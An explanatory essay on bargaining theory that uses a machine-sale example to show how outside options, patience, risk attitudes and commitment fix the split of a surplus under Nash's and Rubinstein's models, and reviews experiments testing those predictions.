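# Outside options, patience, resolve and the limited value of negotiating skill

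## What is there to win in a negotiation?

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics that studies how people who would all gain from an agreement settle its terms. It relies heavily on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It covers negotiations such as house sales, pay talks, the forming of coalition governments, trade treaties and the ending of wars. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how to do so.

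Popular advice on negotiation tends to be about how to behave, such as what to ask for first, when to keep quiet and how to read a face. Economists have mostly studied what each side gets if the talks fail, how long each can wait, and whether the other side believes its refusals. A numerical example makes it easier to see how much difference skill can still make.

### One machine, two limits

A woman owns a machine that is worth 60 to her and 100 to the only interested buyer, in thousands of dollars. If she sells it at price p, she gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. She would do better to keep the machine if the price were below 60, and he would do better to go without it if the price were above 100.

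Those two limits, 60 for the owner and 100 for the buyer, are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. The prices between them make up the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, in which both sides gain from a deal.

Now add the two gains together:

(p − 60) + (100 − p) = 40

Selling the machine creates 40 of new value because the buyer has more use for it than the owner. This total gain, which economists call the surplus, is the same whether the buyer pays 61 or 99. The price only determines how the two of them divide it. At 70 the owner gets 10 of the 40, a surplus share of one quarter. At 80 she gets half, and at 95 she gets seven eighths.

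Sometimes no price suits both sides. If the machine were worth 110 to its owner, the price would have to be both above 110 and below 100, which no amount of negotiating skill could achieve. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching sheet from MIT, calls the distance between the two limits the bargaining range and points out that it can be negative, in which case nobody settles unless at least one side's limit changes. Walking away is then the right result, though it may look like a failure to whoever sent the negotiator.

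### Where the limits come from

The owner's limit is 60 because of what she can do without this buyer. Negotiators call that her BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the term in their 1981 bestseller *Getting to Yes*, according to CRInfo (2003), an online reference work on conflict resolution. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, traces the idea to the earlier "threat" or "disagreement" points of game theory, and summarizes it as asking of any proposed deal, "as compared to what?"

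Sebenius also clears up some confusions caused by the name. A BATNA can itself be a negotiated agreement with somebody else. It can also be further talks with the same party. If delay strengthens one firm while it bankrupts the other, the first firm's best alternative to signing today may be to keep saying no. Everyone has a BATNA, because refusing a deal always has some outcome, even if that outcome is unemployment or jail.

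The owner's value of 60 for the machine can come from the income it earns her. Suppose it earns 6 a year and she discounts future income at 10 percent a year, so that later income is worth less to her. Keeping the machine for ever is then worth 6 ÷ 0.10 = 60. Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, models the sale of a house in the same way, with a seller who draws a steady benefit from living there until she sells.

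That steady benefit is a disagreement payoff, which is what a side gets until the two reach a deal. An outside option is a payoff a side can take only by quitting the talks, such as a rival's offer for the machine.

A year of haggling without a deal would bring the machine's owner about 5.7 in today's money, and she could still sell to the same buyer afterwards. Accepting a rival's offer would end the talks. Muthoo's other example is a married couple. Their disagreement payoffs come from staying married without much cooperation, and their outside options come from divorce.

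Either kind of payoff can set a reservation price. If a dealer offered the owner 75, her reservation price would rise to 75, the ZOPA would shrink to the prices from 75 to 100, and the surplus from dealing with the first buyer would fall to 25. She would not necessarily get a higher price from him, though. If they were going to settle at 80 anyway, it is not obvious why an offer of 75 should change the price.

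### A larger share or a larger surplus

If the owner and buyer negotiate only over price, whatever the owner gains, the buyer loses. Including other terms can make both better off. Suppose the buyer would have to pay a contractor 10 to install the machine, and the owner's crew could do it for 3. With installation included, the buyer will pay up to 110 and the owner needs at least 63. The surplus rises by 7, to 47, because the work goes to whoever does it more cheaply. Negotiations that cover several issues may offer many such trades.

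*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study built on business-school negotiation exercises, expresses the distinction between value creation and value claiming mathematically. Each side's gain is what the deal gives it minus what it would get if the talks failed. The two gains add up to the "total pie", and each side's gain divided by that total is its "pie share". Value creation means making the total larger, and value claiming means shifting the shares.

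A negotiator's share of the gain can therefore be a poor measure of how well she did. Half of 40 is 20, but 45 percent of 47 is a little over 21, so an owner who accepts a smaller share to get the installation deal still comes out ahead. Finding a gain and dividing it are also hard to separate in practice. The extra 7 has to be divided too, and an owner who reveals that installation costs her only 3 helps to find the gain but weakens her claim to it.

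### What counts as skill

Here, negotiating skill means anything that improves a side's result while both sides' alternatives, patience and commitments stay the same. (A commitment is an act that makes backing down later hard or impossible, such as a government's public promise to its voters before trade talks.) Guessing the buyer's limit well, choosing a good opening price and thinking to ask about installation all count as skill. Having a dealer in the next room ready to pay 75 does not, because that is an alternative.

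A working negotiator might find this definition too narrow. Sebenius quotes Steve Holtzman, chief business officer of Millennium Pharmaceuticals as it grew from a start-up into a multibillion-dollar company, on what the firm did whenever a deal looked possible: "we immediately call six other people." In ordinary speech that is good negotiating, but the calls change the firm's alternatives, and a less articulate colleague who found the same six bidders would have the same alternatives. Holtzman also thought that real rival bidders made his own side sound more convincing, so a better position can improve the performance too. The distinction between position and skill is therefore imperfect, but without it "skill" would cover anything that leads to a good price.

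For years, economists tended to agree that the split of a surplus depended on a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, left the outcome to psychological traits that they did not model. But if the only evidence of the owner's ability is that she got 30 of a surplus of 40, her ability can't explain why she got 30 or help predict the next sale.

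In 1950 the mathematician John Nash assumed that two bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill" and asked what else could settle the terms. Binmore and colleagues follow him, and deliberately leave out the question of how to improve one's bargaining skills, which they class as psychological. Their theory is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a manual. If two equally skilled people in the same positions would settle at 80, and the owner gets 86, the extra 6 might come from skill or from something nobody measured. Later versions of Nash's formula include a bargaining weight, a number that tilts the split towards one side, but that weight can represent patience as well as skill.

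### How a strong position passes for talent

A seller who gets a higher price isn't necessarily the better negotiator, because she may have had a better alternative. Suppose two owners of identical machines each face a buyer who would pay up to 100. The first sells for 90, but another firm had already offered her 85, so she gains 5 out of a surplus of 15, or a third. The second sells for 75, and her only alternative was to keep using the machine, which was worth 60 to her. She gains 15 out of a surplus of 40, which is slightly more than a third.

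Patience is harder to correct for, because it need not show up in the reservation prices. In Muthoo's running example, Aruna would sell her house for as little as £50,000 and Mohan would pay as much as £70,000. If the two are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to split the £20,000 surplus evenly and settle at £60,000. If Mohan is desperate for a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price rises to £69,000. In this illustration, Aruna's share of the surplus goes from 50 to 95 percent, although neither side's limit has moved. The same change in shares would raise the price of the machine from 80 to 98. Aruna can get the higher price without any gift for persuasion, as long as she can wait and knows that Mohan can't.

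Money makes it easier to be patient. Muthoo argues that a poor seller is usually more eager to close, and so is a poor country in trade talks, which would help explain why rich countries often get better terms. (Patience is surely not the only reason, since rich countries also have larger markets to offer.) A union with a big strike fund can also hold out longer, as can a firm with a full warehouse. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's government, which had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before taking on the miners' union, so anyone then bargaining for the Board would have looked formidable.

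There is experimental evidence that people misread position in this way. In *Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts*, Morris, Larrick and Su (1999) had 376 MBA students negotiate only the salary that a consulting firm would pay a new recruit. The researchers gave some recruits an alternative job worth about $85,000 and others one worth about $70,000. Recruits with the better alternative settled at $89,210 on average, against $84,670 for the rest, so an extra $15,000 in the alternative brought about $4,500 in salary. It also made deals rarer, with 86 percent of those pairs agreeing, against 97 percent of the others.

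Afterwards the recruiters rated the recruits' personalities, marking only traits they would expect to see again in future dealings, as instructed. They judged the recruits with the better alternative to be less agreeable, at 3.38 against 3.65 on a five-point scale. The gap is modest, but the recruits' characters had nothing to do with who got the better alternative. The recruiters' course had taught them how to estimate the other side's alternative, and on average they correctly guessed which recruits had more to fall back on, yet they still attributed the difference to personality. Morris and colleagues asked about character, not skill, so it is an inference that people would misjudge skill in the same way. Still, a manager who saw only the two average salaries would have good reason to choose the recruits with the better alternative for the next negotiation.

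The manager would not reliably do better by looking at surplus shares. If the surplus is calculated from the reservation prices that the students wrote down before they met, the better-placed recruits took roughly 37 percent of it and the others roughly 52 percent. If it is calculated from the alternatives in the students' instructions, the better-placed recruits took about 84 percent and the others about 73 percent. (These are rough calculations from group averages, which include some pairs that never reached a deal.) There is no reason to think that either group was more talented, so neither gap is evidence of a difference in talent.

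In a second round of the experiment, with 210 students, Morris and colleagues raised the better alternative by $10,000. Recruits with that alternative now set an average limit of $98,020, while the recruiters' average limit was $96,240, so the bargaining range for the average pair was negative. Only 54 percent of these pairs made a deal, compared with 98 percent of pairs in which the recruit had the poor alternative. Many of the recruits who didn't make a deal had probably negotiated well.

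A fair test of skill therefore has to put different people in the same position, with the same fallback, deadline and promises to outsiders, against opponents whose position is also held constant. If there are enough trials to average out luck, any remaining difference in their results is due to skill.

If price is the only term, skill can never be worth more than 40 to the machine's owner, the difference between selling at 60 and selling at 100. If she would have got 80 without any special talent, skill can add at most 20, and the buyer is trying to push the price down. The range itself may not be fixed, however. The installation deal moved both ends of it. A persuasive owner might also convince the buyer that the machine would be worth 110 to him, since his limit depends on what he believes about the machine and about doing without it, and conversation can change those beliefs. How far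 can skill move the price inside the range, and can it move the range?

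## What fixes the split in Nash's theory?

To judge how far skill can move a price, it helps to know the price two equally skilled people would reach. The usual estimate goes back to a paper John Nash wrote as an undergraduate for an elective course in international economics. He did not yet know game theory existed, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). The main example in the published version, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), is two people swapping items such as a ball, a bat and a knife.

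### Four conditions on a deal

Nash takes two people who could both gain by cooperating and asks what each should expect to get. He assumes that they are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences. In the 1950 paper, neither can affect the other without consent, so each gets a disagreement payoff if they fail to agree.

Nash measures gains in utility, a number for how much a person wants something, derived from that person's choices between gambles. To adapt his example, if Mr. Smith likes a certain Buick as much as a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing, the Buick's utility is halfway between the utility of the Cadillac and that of nothing. These numbers have no natural unit, so doubling all of Mr. Smith's utilities would describe the same tastes.

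Nash then imposes four conditions on the deal:

1. Efficiency: the two never settle on a deal if another one would make both of them better off.
2. Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally. This is where the assumption of equal skill comes in.
3. Scale: changing the units of either person's utility does not change the deal.
4. Irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose a certain deal from a large set, they would still choose it after losing some of the deals they were not going to choose.

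The condition on irrelevant alternatives is the least obvious. Suppose the owner and buyer of the machine would settle at 80, and a new law forbids any price above 90. Under Nash's condition they still settle at 80, even though the law removed only prices the owner would have preferred. Nash argues that two people who regard 80 as the right price could have agreed beforehand to ignore everything above 90.

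### Why the product

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains.

Since units of utility are arbitrary, we can rescale each person's utility so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each of them a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If a deal with gains of 3 and 0.5 were available, for example, the two could agree on a lottery with a 10 percent chance of that deal and a 90 percent chance of the original one. Their expected gains would be 1.2 and 0.95, with a product of 1.14. That is more than 1, so the original deal would not have had the largest product.

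Next, we can imagine a larger, symmetrical set of deals that contains all the real ones, and in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. The two would choose gains of 1 each from this set, by symmetry and efficiency. Removing the deals that aren't really available leaves that one in place, so they choose it in the real situation too, by the condition on irrelevant alternatives.

Nobody in this argument multiplies anything at the bargaining table, and Nash does not assume that large products are good in themselves. For the machine, the product is

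(p − 60) × (100 − p)

which is 300 at a price of 70, 300 again at 90, and 400 at 80, its highest value. Nash's theory therefore puts the price at 80. When the two can pay each other in money and value each dollar equally, he points out, they make the same money profit. Efficiency and symmetry would be enough to get that far. The other two conditions are needed for lopsided cases.

The gains in Nash's own example are lopsided because Bill and Jack have no money. In the deal with the largest product of gains, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean Bill did better, because the two gains are in different units. If all of Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, the same swap would still have the largest product. A rule that maximized the sum of the gains would instead favor moving nearly every object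 to Jack after this change of units.

### The price of caution

Nash's bargainers can differ in how they feel about risk, and this changes the split. Suppose the buyer's utility is simply his gain in money, while the owner's is the square root of hers. She would then accept a certain gain of 10 in place of an even chance of gaining 40, which makes her very cautious. If x is her share of the surplus, the product to maximize is

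√x × (1 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = 2x, so x is one third. She gains 13.3 and the price is 73.3.

At a price of 80, each side gains 20. If the price falls by 1, the buyer's gain rises by 5 percent but the owner's utility falls by only about 2.5 percent, so their product rises. The product keeps rising until the price reaches 73.3. The owner cares a lot about getting some gain but much less about the last few thousand dollars of it, so she gives those up readily.

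Shalev (1997) credits the general result to the economist Yakar Kannai, who noted in 1977 that when two risk-averse people divide something, Nash's solution gives each person more the less risk averse he is. This can fail when agreements are themselves gambles that could leave someone worse off than no deal, a case Roth and Rothblum (1982) studied in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. A cautious person can then do better than a bold one, because the other side has to offer better terms to make the risk acceptable. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between caution and weak bargaining "highly fragile". They argue that it can fail if one person is more risk averse than another over almost all outcomes, but not all.

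A cautious owner who looked relaxed might get more than 73.3. Nash leaves no room for that, since his bargainers know each other's preferences.

### Weights and the ceiling on skill

Without the symmetry condition, the two sides no longer have to gain equally in a symmetrical situation. The usual way to allow for this is to raise the owner's gain to the power w and the buyer's to the power 1 − w before multiplying. The number w is her bargaining weight, and at 0.5 the result is the same as Nash's. If both sides value money at face value, the largest weighted product occurs when their gains are in the ratio w to 1 − w. That leads to a simple formula:

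payoff = own disagreement payoff + weight × surplus

The owner gets a price of 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80 with equal weights. If she becomes a much better negotiator and her weight rises to 0.75, the price rises to 90, so the improvement is worth 10.

If the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere for 70, the ZOPA runs only from 60 to 70, and the surplus is 10. The same improvement then raises the price from 65 to 67.5, so it is worth 2.5. In general, extra skill at dividing a surplus is worth the increase in weight multiplied by the width of the ZOPA.

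| Buyer's limit | Price at weight 0.5 | Price at weight 0.75 | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 80 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 70 | 65 | 67.5 | 2.5 |
| 62 | 61 | 61.5 | 0.5 |

The excellent negotiator whose buyer has an alternative at 70 ends up with 67.5, well below the 80 that an average one gets from a buyer with no alternative. Even a weight of 1, which would leave the buyer with no gain at all, would bring her only 70. (Economists disagree about whether a rival's offer should count as a disagreement payoff, since the buyer has to quit the talks to take it. But on any account he won't knowingly pay more than 70.)

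The ceiling is proportional to the stakes, so it can still be high. In a merger with a ZOPA 400 million dollars wide, raising a side's weight by 0.05 is worth 20 million to that side, which would pay for a lot of advice. The ceiling also doesn't apply to skill that enlarges the surplus. If the owner thinks to include installation, the surplus rises from 40 to 47, and with equal weights she gains another 3.5.

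### What else is in the weight

The weight is the part of the split that the analyst can't explain by the parties' alternatives, so it isn't a measure of skill. For example, an observer who knew only the money amounts would see the cautious owner take a third of the surplus and give her a weight of one third, although Nash assumed that she and the buyer were equally skilled.

Binmore and colleagues describe other sources of unequal weights. One is patience. In a model where the two take turns making offers, the owner's weight is about 0.75 if the buyer discounts the future three times as fast as she does. In another model, which they trace to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the weights come from each side's beliefs about what type of person the other is. A weight calculated from a single sale can also reflect luck, such as the buyer happening to be tired that afternoon.

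Every price between the two limits fits some weight between 0 and 1, so a single sale can never prove the weighted formula wrong. The formula makes a testable prediction only if something fixes the weight in advance, such as the same negotiator's results in earlier sales or a separate measurement of patience.

### Choosing a threat first

In his 1950 paper, Nash took the disagreement payoffs as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended the theory to cases where each side can also harm the other. In Binmore and colleagues' account of the model, each side first announces what it will do if there is no agreement, and must carry this out if the talks fail. The two then bargain, measuring their gains from the payoffs they would get if both carried out their threats.

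Suppose the machine's owner also services the buyer's other equipment, and can bind herself to stop if he doesn't buy. Stopping would cost her 4 and cost him 16. Her payoff from no deal falls to 56, and he would now pay up to 116 for the machine, since buying it also keeps the service. The midpoint is 86, so the threat adds 6 to the price, half the difference between the harm to him and the harm to her, without changing what the machine is worth to anyone. A threat that would hurt her more than him would lower the price.

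The buyer can also make threats. If he could bind himself to do something that would cost him 3 and her 9, the price would fall back to 83. Whatever one side gains from a better threat, the other loses. Nash proved that this contest has an equilibrium, a pair of threats that neither side would want to change on its own, and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

With a harsh enough threat, the price could even exceed 100, because the buyer would be paying partly to avoid harm. But the owner must be able to commit to the threat. Without that commitment, even a tactful owner would gain nothing from it, because the buyer knows that if the talks failed, she would prefer not to lose the 4. Binmore and colleagues warn that the theory's conclusions mean little unless the threats are binding.

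### Must rational people split evenly?

In the seminar on Nash's work, Harsanyi lists the Nash solution among Nash's fundamental contributions. He had earlier defended its symmetry condition by arguing that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he would himself in the same position. Schelling (1980) disputes this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and they quickly agree that A gets $80 and B gets $20. B expected A to insist on $80, A expected B to accept $20, and each knew what the other expected. Schelling can't find a mistake by either of them. If B had insisted on $50 instead, both would have been in error, and Schelling says that nobody could tell from the evidence which one was irrational, or whether both were.

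The two bargainers need a way to reach the same expectation, since there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the penny with something for each. Schelling says they use any clue they can both see, such as a note on a blackboard or news that another pair split the money 80 to 20. An even split is one such clue, and it may be the only one when two anonymous people are dividing money with no context. He suspects that Nash's solution appeals to game theorists for much the same reason, because it is the one point that stands out when there is only the mathematics to look at.

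This does only limited damage to Nash's theory, since 80 is still a sensible guess for the machine when nothing else draws both sides to another price. But in Schelling's argument, skill matters in a way that Nash left out. Schelling writes that coordinating expectations depends "on skill and on context", and an owner who casually mentions that a similar machine sold for 90 may be supplying the clue that leads both sides to expect that price.

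The condition on irrelevant alternatives also has a rival. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, start from a different set of four axioms and reach a unique solution in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. With no limit on the price, the result is again 80. But if a law caps the price at 90, the owner can hope to gain at most 30 and the buyer 40, so they divide the surplus 3 to 4 and the price drops to about 77. Many people would find this price at least as natural as Nash's 80.

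### Bargaining games behind the axioms

All these axioms describe a result but not how anyone reaches it. They include no offers, refusals or impatience. It is therefore hard to tell from the axioms alone whether Nash's solution or Kalai and Smorodinsky's fits a particular negotiation.

Nash meant the axioms to be paired with a model of the negotiation itself. The first version of his second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), already derives the solution from each. At the seminar, Harsanyi quoted a passage in which Nash proposes to turn the steps of a negotiation into moves in a larger game and solve that game. Economists call this the Nash program.

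In Nash's own game, the owner and buyer each name a price at the same moment, and they trade if the two prices are compatible. If both name 90, neither can do better by changing alone, but the same is true if both name 65, so the game does not settle the price. Nash then made the two slightly unsure which prices are compatible, so each has to weigh a little more money against a slightly higher risk of no deal. Asking for an extra 1 adds the same risk whoever does it, and each risks losing their own gain from the trade. Both are content to stop asking for more only when those gains are equal, so as the uncertainty shrinks, the price approaches 80.

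Another route to Nash's split, which Binmore and colleagues trace to the economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930, looks more like haggling. Say the owner asks for 90 and the buyer offers 75. Each could do better by 15 by holding out. The owner risks losing the 15 she would make by accepting his offer, while the buyer risks only the 10 he would make at her price. She has more to lose relative to what she might win, so she gives way first. In general, the side whose proposal gives the smaller product of the two gains concedes, and here the product is 300 at her price and 375 at his. A series of small concessions of this sort ends at 80.

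Rasmusen similarly gets an even split from the idea that whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. Yildiz, in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, considers an arbitrator who must pick one of the two sides' final offers, as arbitrators do in American baseball salary disputes. If the arbitrator picks the offer with the larger product and the sides submit their offers at the same time, both offer Nash's solution. If they submit in turn, the result is the same as in a model where they alternate offers indefinitely.

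This work continues, and Serrano (2020) argues in *Sixty-seven years of the Nash program* that it should not be retired yet. But it has not established one solution as the right one. Hervé Moulin found a game that starts with players bidding for the right to make the first proposal, and it leads to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. Binmore and colleagues question whether such an auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense, but concede that real negotiators rarely follow any of the exact procedures that theorists study. The choice between solutions therefore depends on which game most resembles the negotiation. For most sales, that is a game in which people trade offers and lose something by waiting.

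## Why does patience matter when offers alternate?

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analyzed a game of that kind. The owner names a price for the machine, and the buyer either accepts it or waits one round and names his own price. She can then accept his price or wait another round and make a new offer. They can go on like this forever, and neither has to stand by an offer the other has refused.

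A gain is worth less to both the owner and the buyer if it comes later. Each has a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit received one round later. If the owner's is 0.9, a gain of 20 in the next round is worth 18 to her now. Only the surplus of 40 loses value through delay, because the machine keeps earning its income until she sells it.

### Counting back from a last round

The game is easier to follow with a time limit, which is how the economist Ingolf Ståhl had studied it earlier. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Crawford, 2013), begins with a single round. If the buyer must take the owner's offer or get nothing, the owner can ask for almost all of the 40, and the buyer still does better to accept.

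With two rounds, the buyer makes the last offer. He could take the whole 40 in round two, which is worth 36 to him today if his discount factor is also 0.9. The owner therefore has to offer him 36 in round one, and keeps 4. With three rounds, she makes the last offer again and keeps 36.4. Solving the last round first and working back to the start is called backward induction.

Whoever makes the last offer does very well in a short game, but the advantage shrinks as the game gets longer. The owner keeps about 20.7 if there are 40 rounds and about 21.3 if there are 41.

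### The short proof

Without a time limit, there is no last round to count back from. Rubinstein's proof is difficult because it covers many kinds of bargaining cost, as Rasmusen explains in his notes on the paper. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a shorter proof, which relies on the owner facing the same game every time it is her turn to propose.

An equilibrium here is a pair of plans that neither side would want to depart from at any point, including points they never expect to reach. The surplus is 1, the owner's discount factor is d1 and the buyer's is d2. Let H be the highest share the owner can get in any equilibrium when it is her turn to propose.

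1. In round three it is her turn, so she can get at most H.
2. In round two the buyer proposes. Refusing him is worth at most d1 × H to her, so she will accept anything better than that. He can therefore keep at least 1 − d1 × H.
3. In round one she proposes. He will refuse anything below d2 × (1 − d1 × H), since he can do better by waiting. She can therefore keep at most 1 − d2 × (1 − d1 × H).

Rounds one and three are the same game, so H is also the most she can get in round one. That means H cannot be larger than 1 − d2 × (1 − d1 × H), which rearranges to

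H ≤ (1 − d2) ÷ (1 − d1 × d2)

Let L be the lowest share she could get in any equilibrium. The same three steps, with "at most" and "at least" swapped, show that L cannot be smaller than that fraction. Since the lowest share cannot exceed the highest, both must equal the fraction, so the game has only one equilibrium division.

When both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or 0.526 of the surplus. If the owner goes first, the machine sells for about 81. The buyer gets 0.474 and gains nothing by refusing, because he would then become the proposer and get 0.526 one round later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 to him today.

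If the buyer is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the owner's share rises to 0.714 and the price to about 88.6. The buyer accepts less because waiting for his turn to make an offer is worth less to him.

### Faster offers

The owner's small advantage from going first depends on how long the buyer has to wait before he can reply. People can usually answer an offer within days or minutes, so economists often look at what happens as the gap between offers shrinks towards zero. The owner's share then approaches

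buyer's discount rate ÷ (owner's discount rate + buyer's discount rate)

Suppose the seller discounts the future at 5 percent a year and the buyer at 10 percent. At 5 percent, the machine must earn the seller 3 a year to be worth 60 to her. Her share of the gain from trade is 10 ÷ 15, or two thirds, and the price is about 86.7. With a year between offers, the price would be 87.3 if the seller made the first offer and 86.0 if the buyer did. With a week between offers, the difference would be less than $30 on a machine selling for almost $87,000.

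Only the ratio of the two rates affects this limit. Rates of 0.5 and 1 percent would also give the owner two thirds, though neither side would lose much by waiting a month. The buyer loses very little from a week's delay, but he loses twice as much as the owner does, and two rational people who know this settle on a price nearly 7 above the midpoint.

### Why talk changes nothing

In Rubinstein's equilibrium the buyer accepts the first offer. The owner knows what waiting is worth to him, so she offers him exactly that much. Delay would shrink the surplus.

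Suppose the owner asks for 95 instead and announces that she will never take less. With both discount factors at 0.9, the buyer can refuse and offer about 79. If she turned that down, she could expect at best to sell for about 81 one round later, which is worth no more to her than selling for 79 now. So she accepts, and the buyer, who can work this out in advance, ignores her announcement. Binmore and colleagues write that an opponent can dismiss such threats as "mere bombast" unless it would really pay to carry them out. The outcome would be different if the owner could bind herself to 95.

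Negotiating skill therefore affects neither the offer nor the response in this model. Both sides reason perfectly and know each other's discount factors, so neither has anything to discover or conceal.

It also means that nobody in the model ever makes a second offer. One possible explanation for real haggling is that people don't know how patient their opponents are. Rubinstein studied this in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), where the second player is one of two types and the first doesn't know which. The outcome then depends on what the first player initially believes about the second. A buyer who is desperate for the machine but seems relaxed could gain, so negotiating skill could matter again.

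Rational players can also delay agreement when both are fully informed. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, what the two sides earn in each round without a deal depends on how they treat each other in the meantime. If they are patient enough, the game can have several equilibria, and in some of them the players agree only after a wasteful delay.

The result that there is only one equilibrium also depends on other assumptions. If two people can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, according to Binmore and colleagues. They think people usually notice smaller differences in money than in delay, in which case the problem doesn't arise. With three bargainers who must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium even if the players are much less patient.

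The kind of cost also matters. Suppose each side pays a fixed fee per round of talks instead of losing a percentage of the surplus, and the owner makes the first offer. If she pays 1 per round and the buyer pays 2, she gets the entire 40 under Rubinstein's theory. If she pays 2 and he pays 1, she gets only 1. Few people would expect so small a change in lawyers' fees to move the price of the machine from 100 to 61.

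### Delay or breakdown?

People also settle because they fear the deal will fall through. The buyer's budget might be cut, or the machine might break. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compare a game in which the players are impatient with one in which they don't mind waiting but any refusal might end the talks for good. Each game has a unique equilibrium, whose outcome approaches Nash's solution as the loss or risk from one more round becomes negligible.

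But the two games require different numbers in Nash's formula. If the parties settle to avoid delay, the disagreement payoffs are what each side gets while the talks continue, and the more patient side has the larger bargaining weight. If they settle to avoid the risk of a breakdown, the disagreement payoffs are what each side would get after one, and the weights are equal.

A worker is on strike from a job where her work is worth 1,000 a week to the firm. She gets 200 a week in strike pay and could earn 500 in another job, while the firm makes nothing from her work without a deal. If the two sides are equally patient and only delay matters, they split the gain of 800 over the strike payoffs equally, and the wage is 200 + 400 = 600. If their main worry is that the plant will close and she will have to take the other job, they split the gain of 500 over that outcome equally, and the wage is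 500 + 250 = 750.

Binmore and colleagues note that economists commonly ignore timing in wage talks and measure gains from what each side would get by walking out. In this example, that would put the wage at 750 even in an ordinary strike, where the theory supports 600. (What she could earn by quitting can still matter, but in a different way.)

The two motives can also operate together. The owner discounts at 5 percent and the buyer at 10. If there is also a 15 percent annual risk that the sale collapses, leaving her with the machine and him with nothing, the risk works like an extra 15 points on both discount rates. Her share becomes 25 ÷ 45, or 56 percent, and the price falls from 86.7 to 82.2. Her patience is worth less because something outside her control may end the talks before the buyer's impatience does.

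The owner in the earlier example got only 73.3 because she disliked gambling. That dislike reduces what she gets only when the negotiation might break down. If the only danger is delay, what she gets depends instead on how she compares money now with money later.

### Do people bargain this way?

Economists began to test these predictions soon after Rubinstein's paper appeared. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985), in *Testing Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, had pairs of students divide 100 pence. If the second player refused the first player's offer, the sum shrank to 25 pence and the second player proposed how to divide it. By backward induction, the first player should offer about 25 pence, since the second can't get more by refusing.

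Most people playing for the first time offered close to half. But when people who had previously played second moved first, their most common offer was about 25 pence. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton took this to mean that people start with an even split because it is an obvious compromise, and abandon it once they understand the game.

Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, got the same result with two rounds but not with more. Whatever the number of rounds, most first players offered the full value of the round-two pie. That is the right offer in a two-round game, where the second player could keep all of that pie. It is too generous in a longer game, because the second player would have to leave something for the first. These players seem to have looked only one round ahead, so the theory's earlier success may have been partly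 a coincidence.

Ochs and Roth (1989) varied the conditions of the game to see whether offers at least moved in the direction the theory predicted. *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak's survey of these experiments, reports that they did not do so reliably. Ochs and Roth also pointed out that players often refused an offer and then proposed a division that would give them less money, which poor arithmetic can't easily explain. For example, someone might refuse $1.50 of a $5 pie, see the pie shrink to $2.50, and ask for half of that, which is $1.25.

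Ochs and Roth reanalyzed data from earlier experiments and found much the same. They suggested that players cared about something besides money. In Zwick and Mak's reading, players mostly dislike being treated unfairly themselves and are not necessarily trying to be fair to others, while proposers look for the smallest offer the other person will tolerate.

### Separating fairness from foresight

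A generous first offer could come from a sense of fairness, from fear that a low offer will cause offense, or from not having worked out the later rounds. In *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993), Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson describe an experiment that could help tell these explanations apart. Players divide $5.00, which shrinks to $2.50 in round two and $1.25 in round three, while software records which amounts they look at as they bargain.

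The first player would get the whole $1.25 in round three. In round two, the second player would therefore have to offer $1.25, leaving $1.25 for himself. So the first player should offer him $1.25 at the start and keep $3.75.

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, found an average offer of $2.11, much closer to half the pie than to $1.25. Records of what players looked at help explain why. Backward induction requires a player to study the amount in round three, then round two, then round one. Unless the researchers had taught them to do this, players did not look at the amounts in that order or for long enough.

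The researchers then had people bargain with computer players and told them the computers would play the equilibrium perfectly. Such a computer doesn't take offense, and people have little reason to be generous to it.

| First player's situation | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Facing another person | $2.11 |
| Facing a computer | $1.84 |
| Facing a computer, after lessons in backward induction | $1.22 |
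| Equilibrium | $1.25 |

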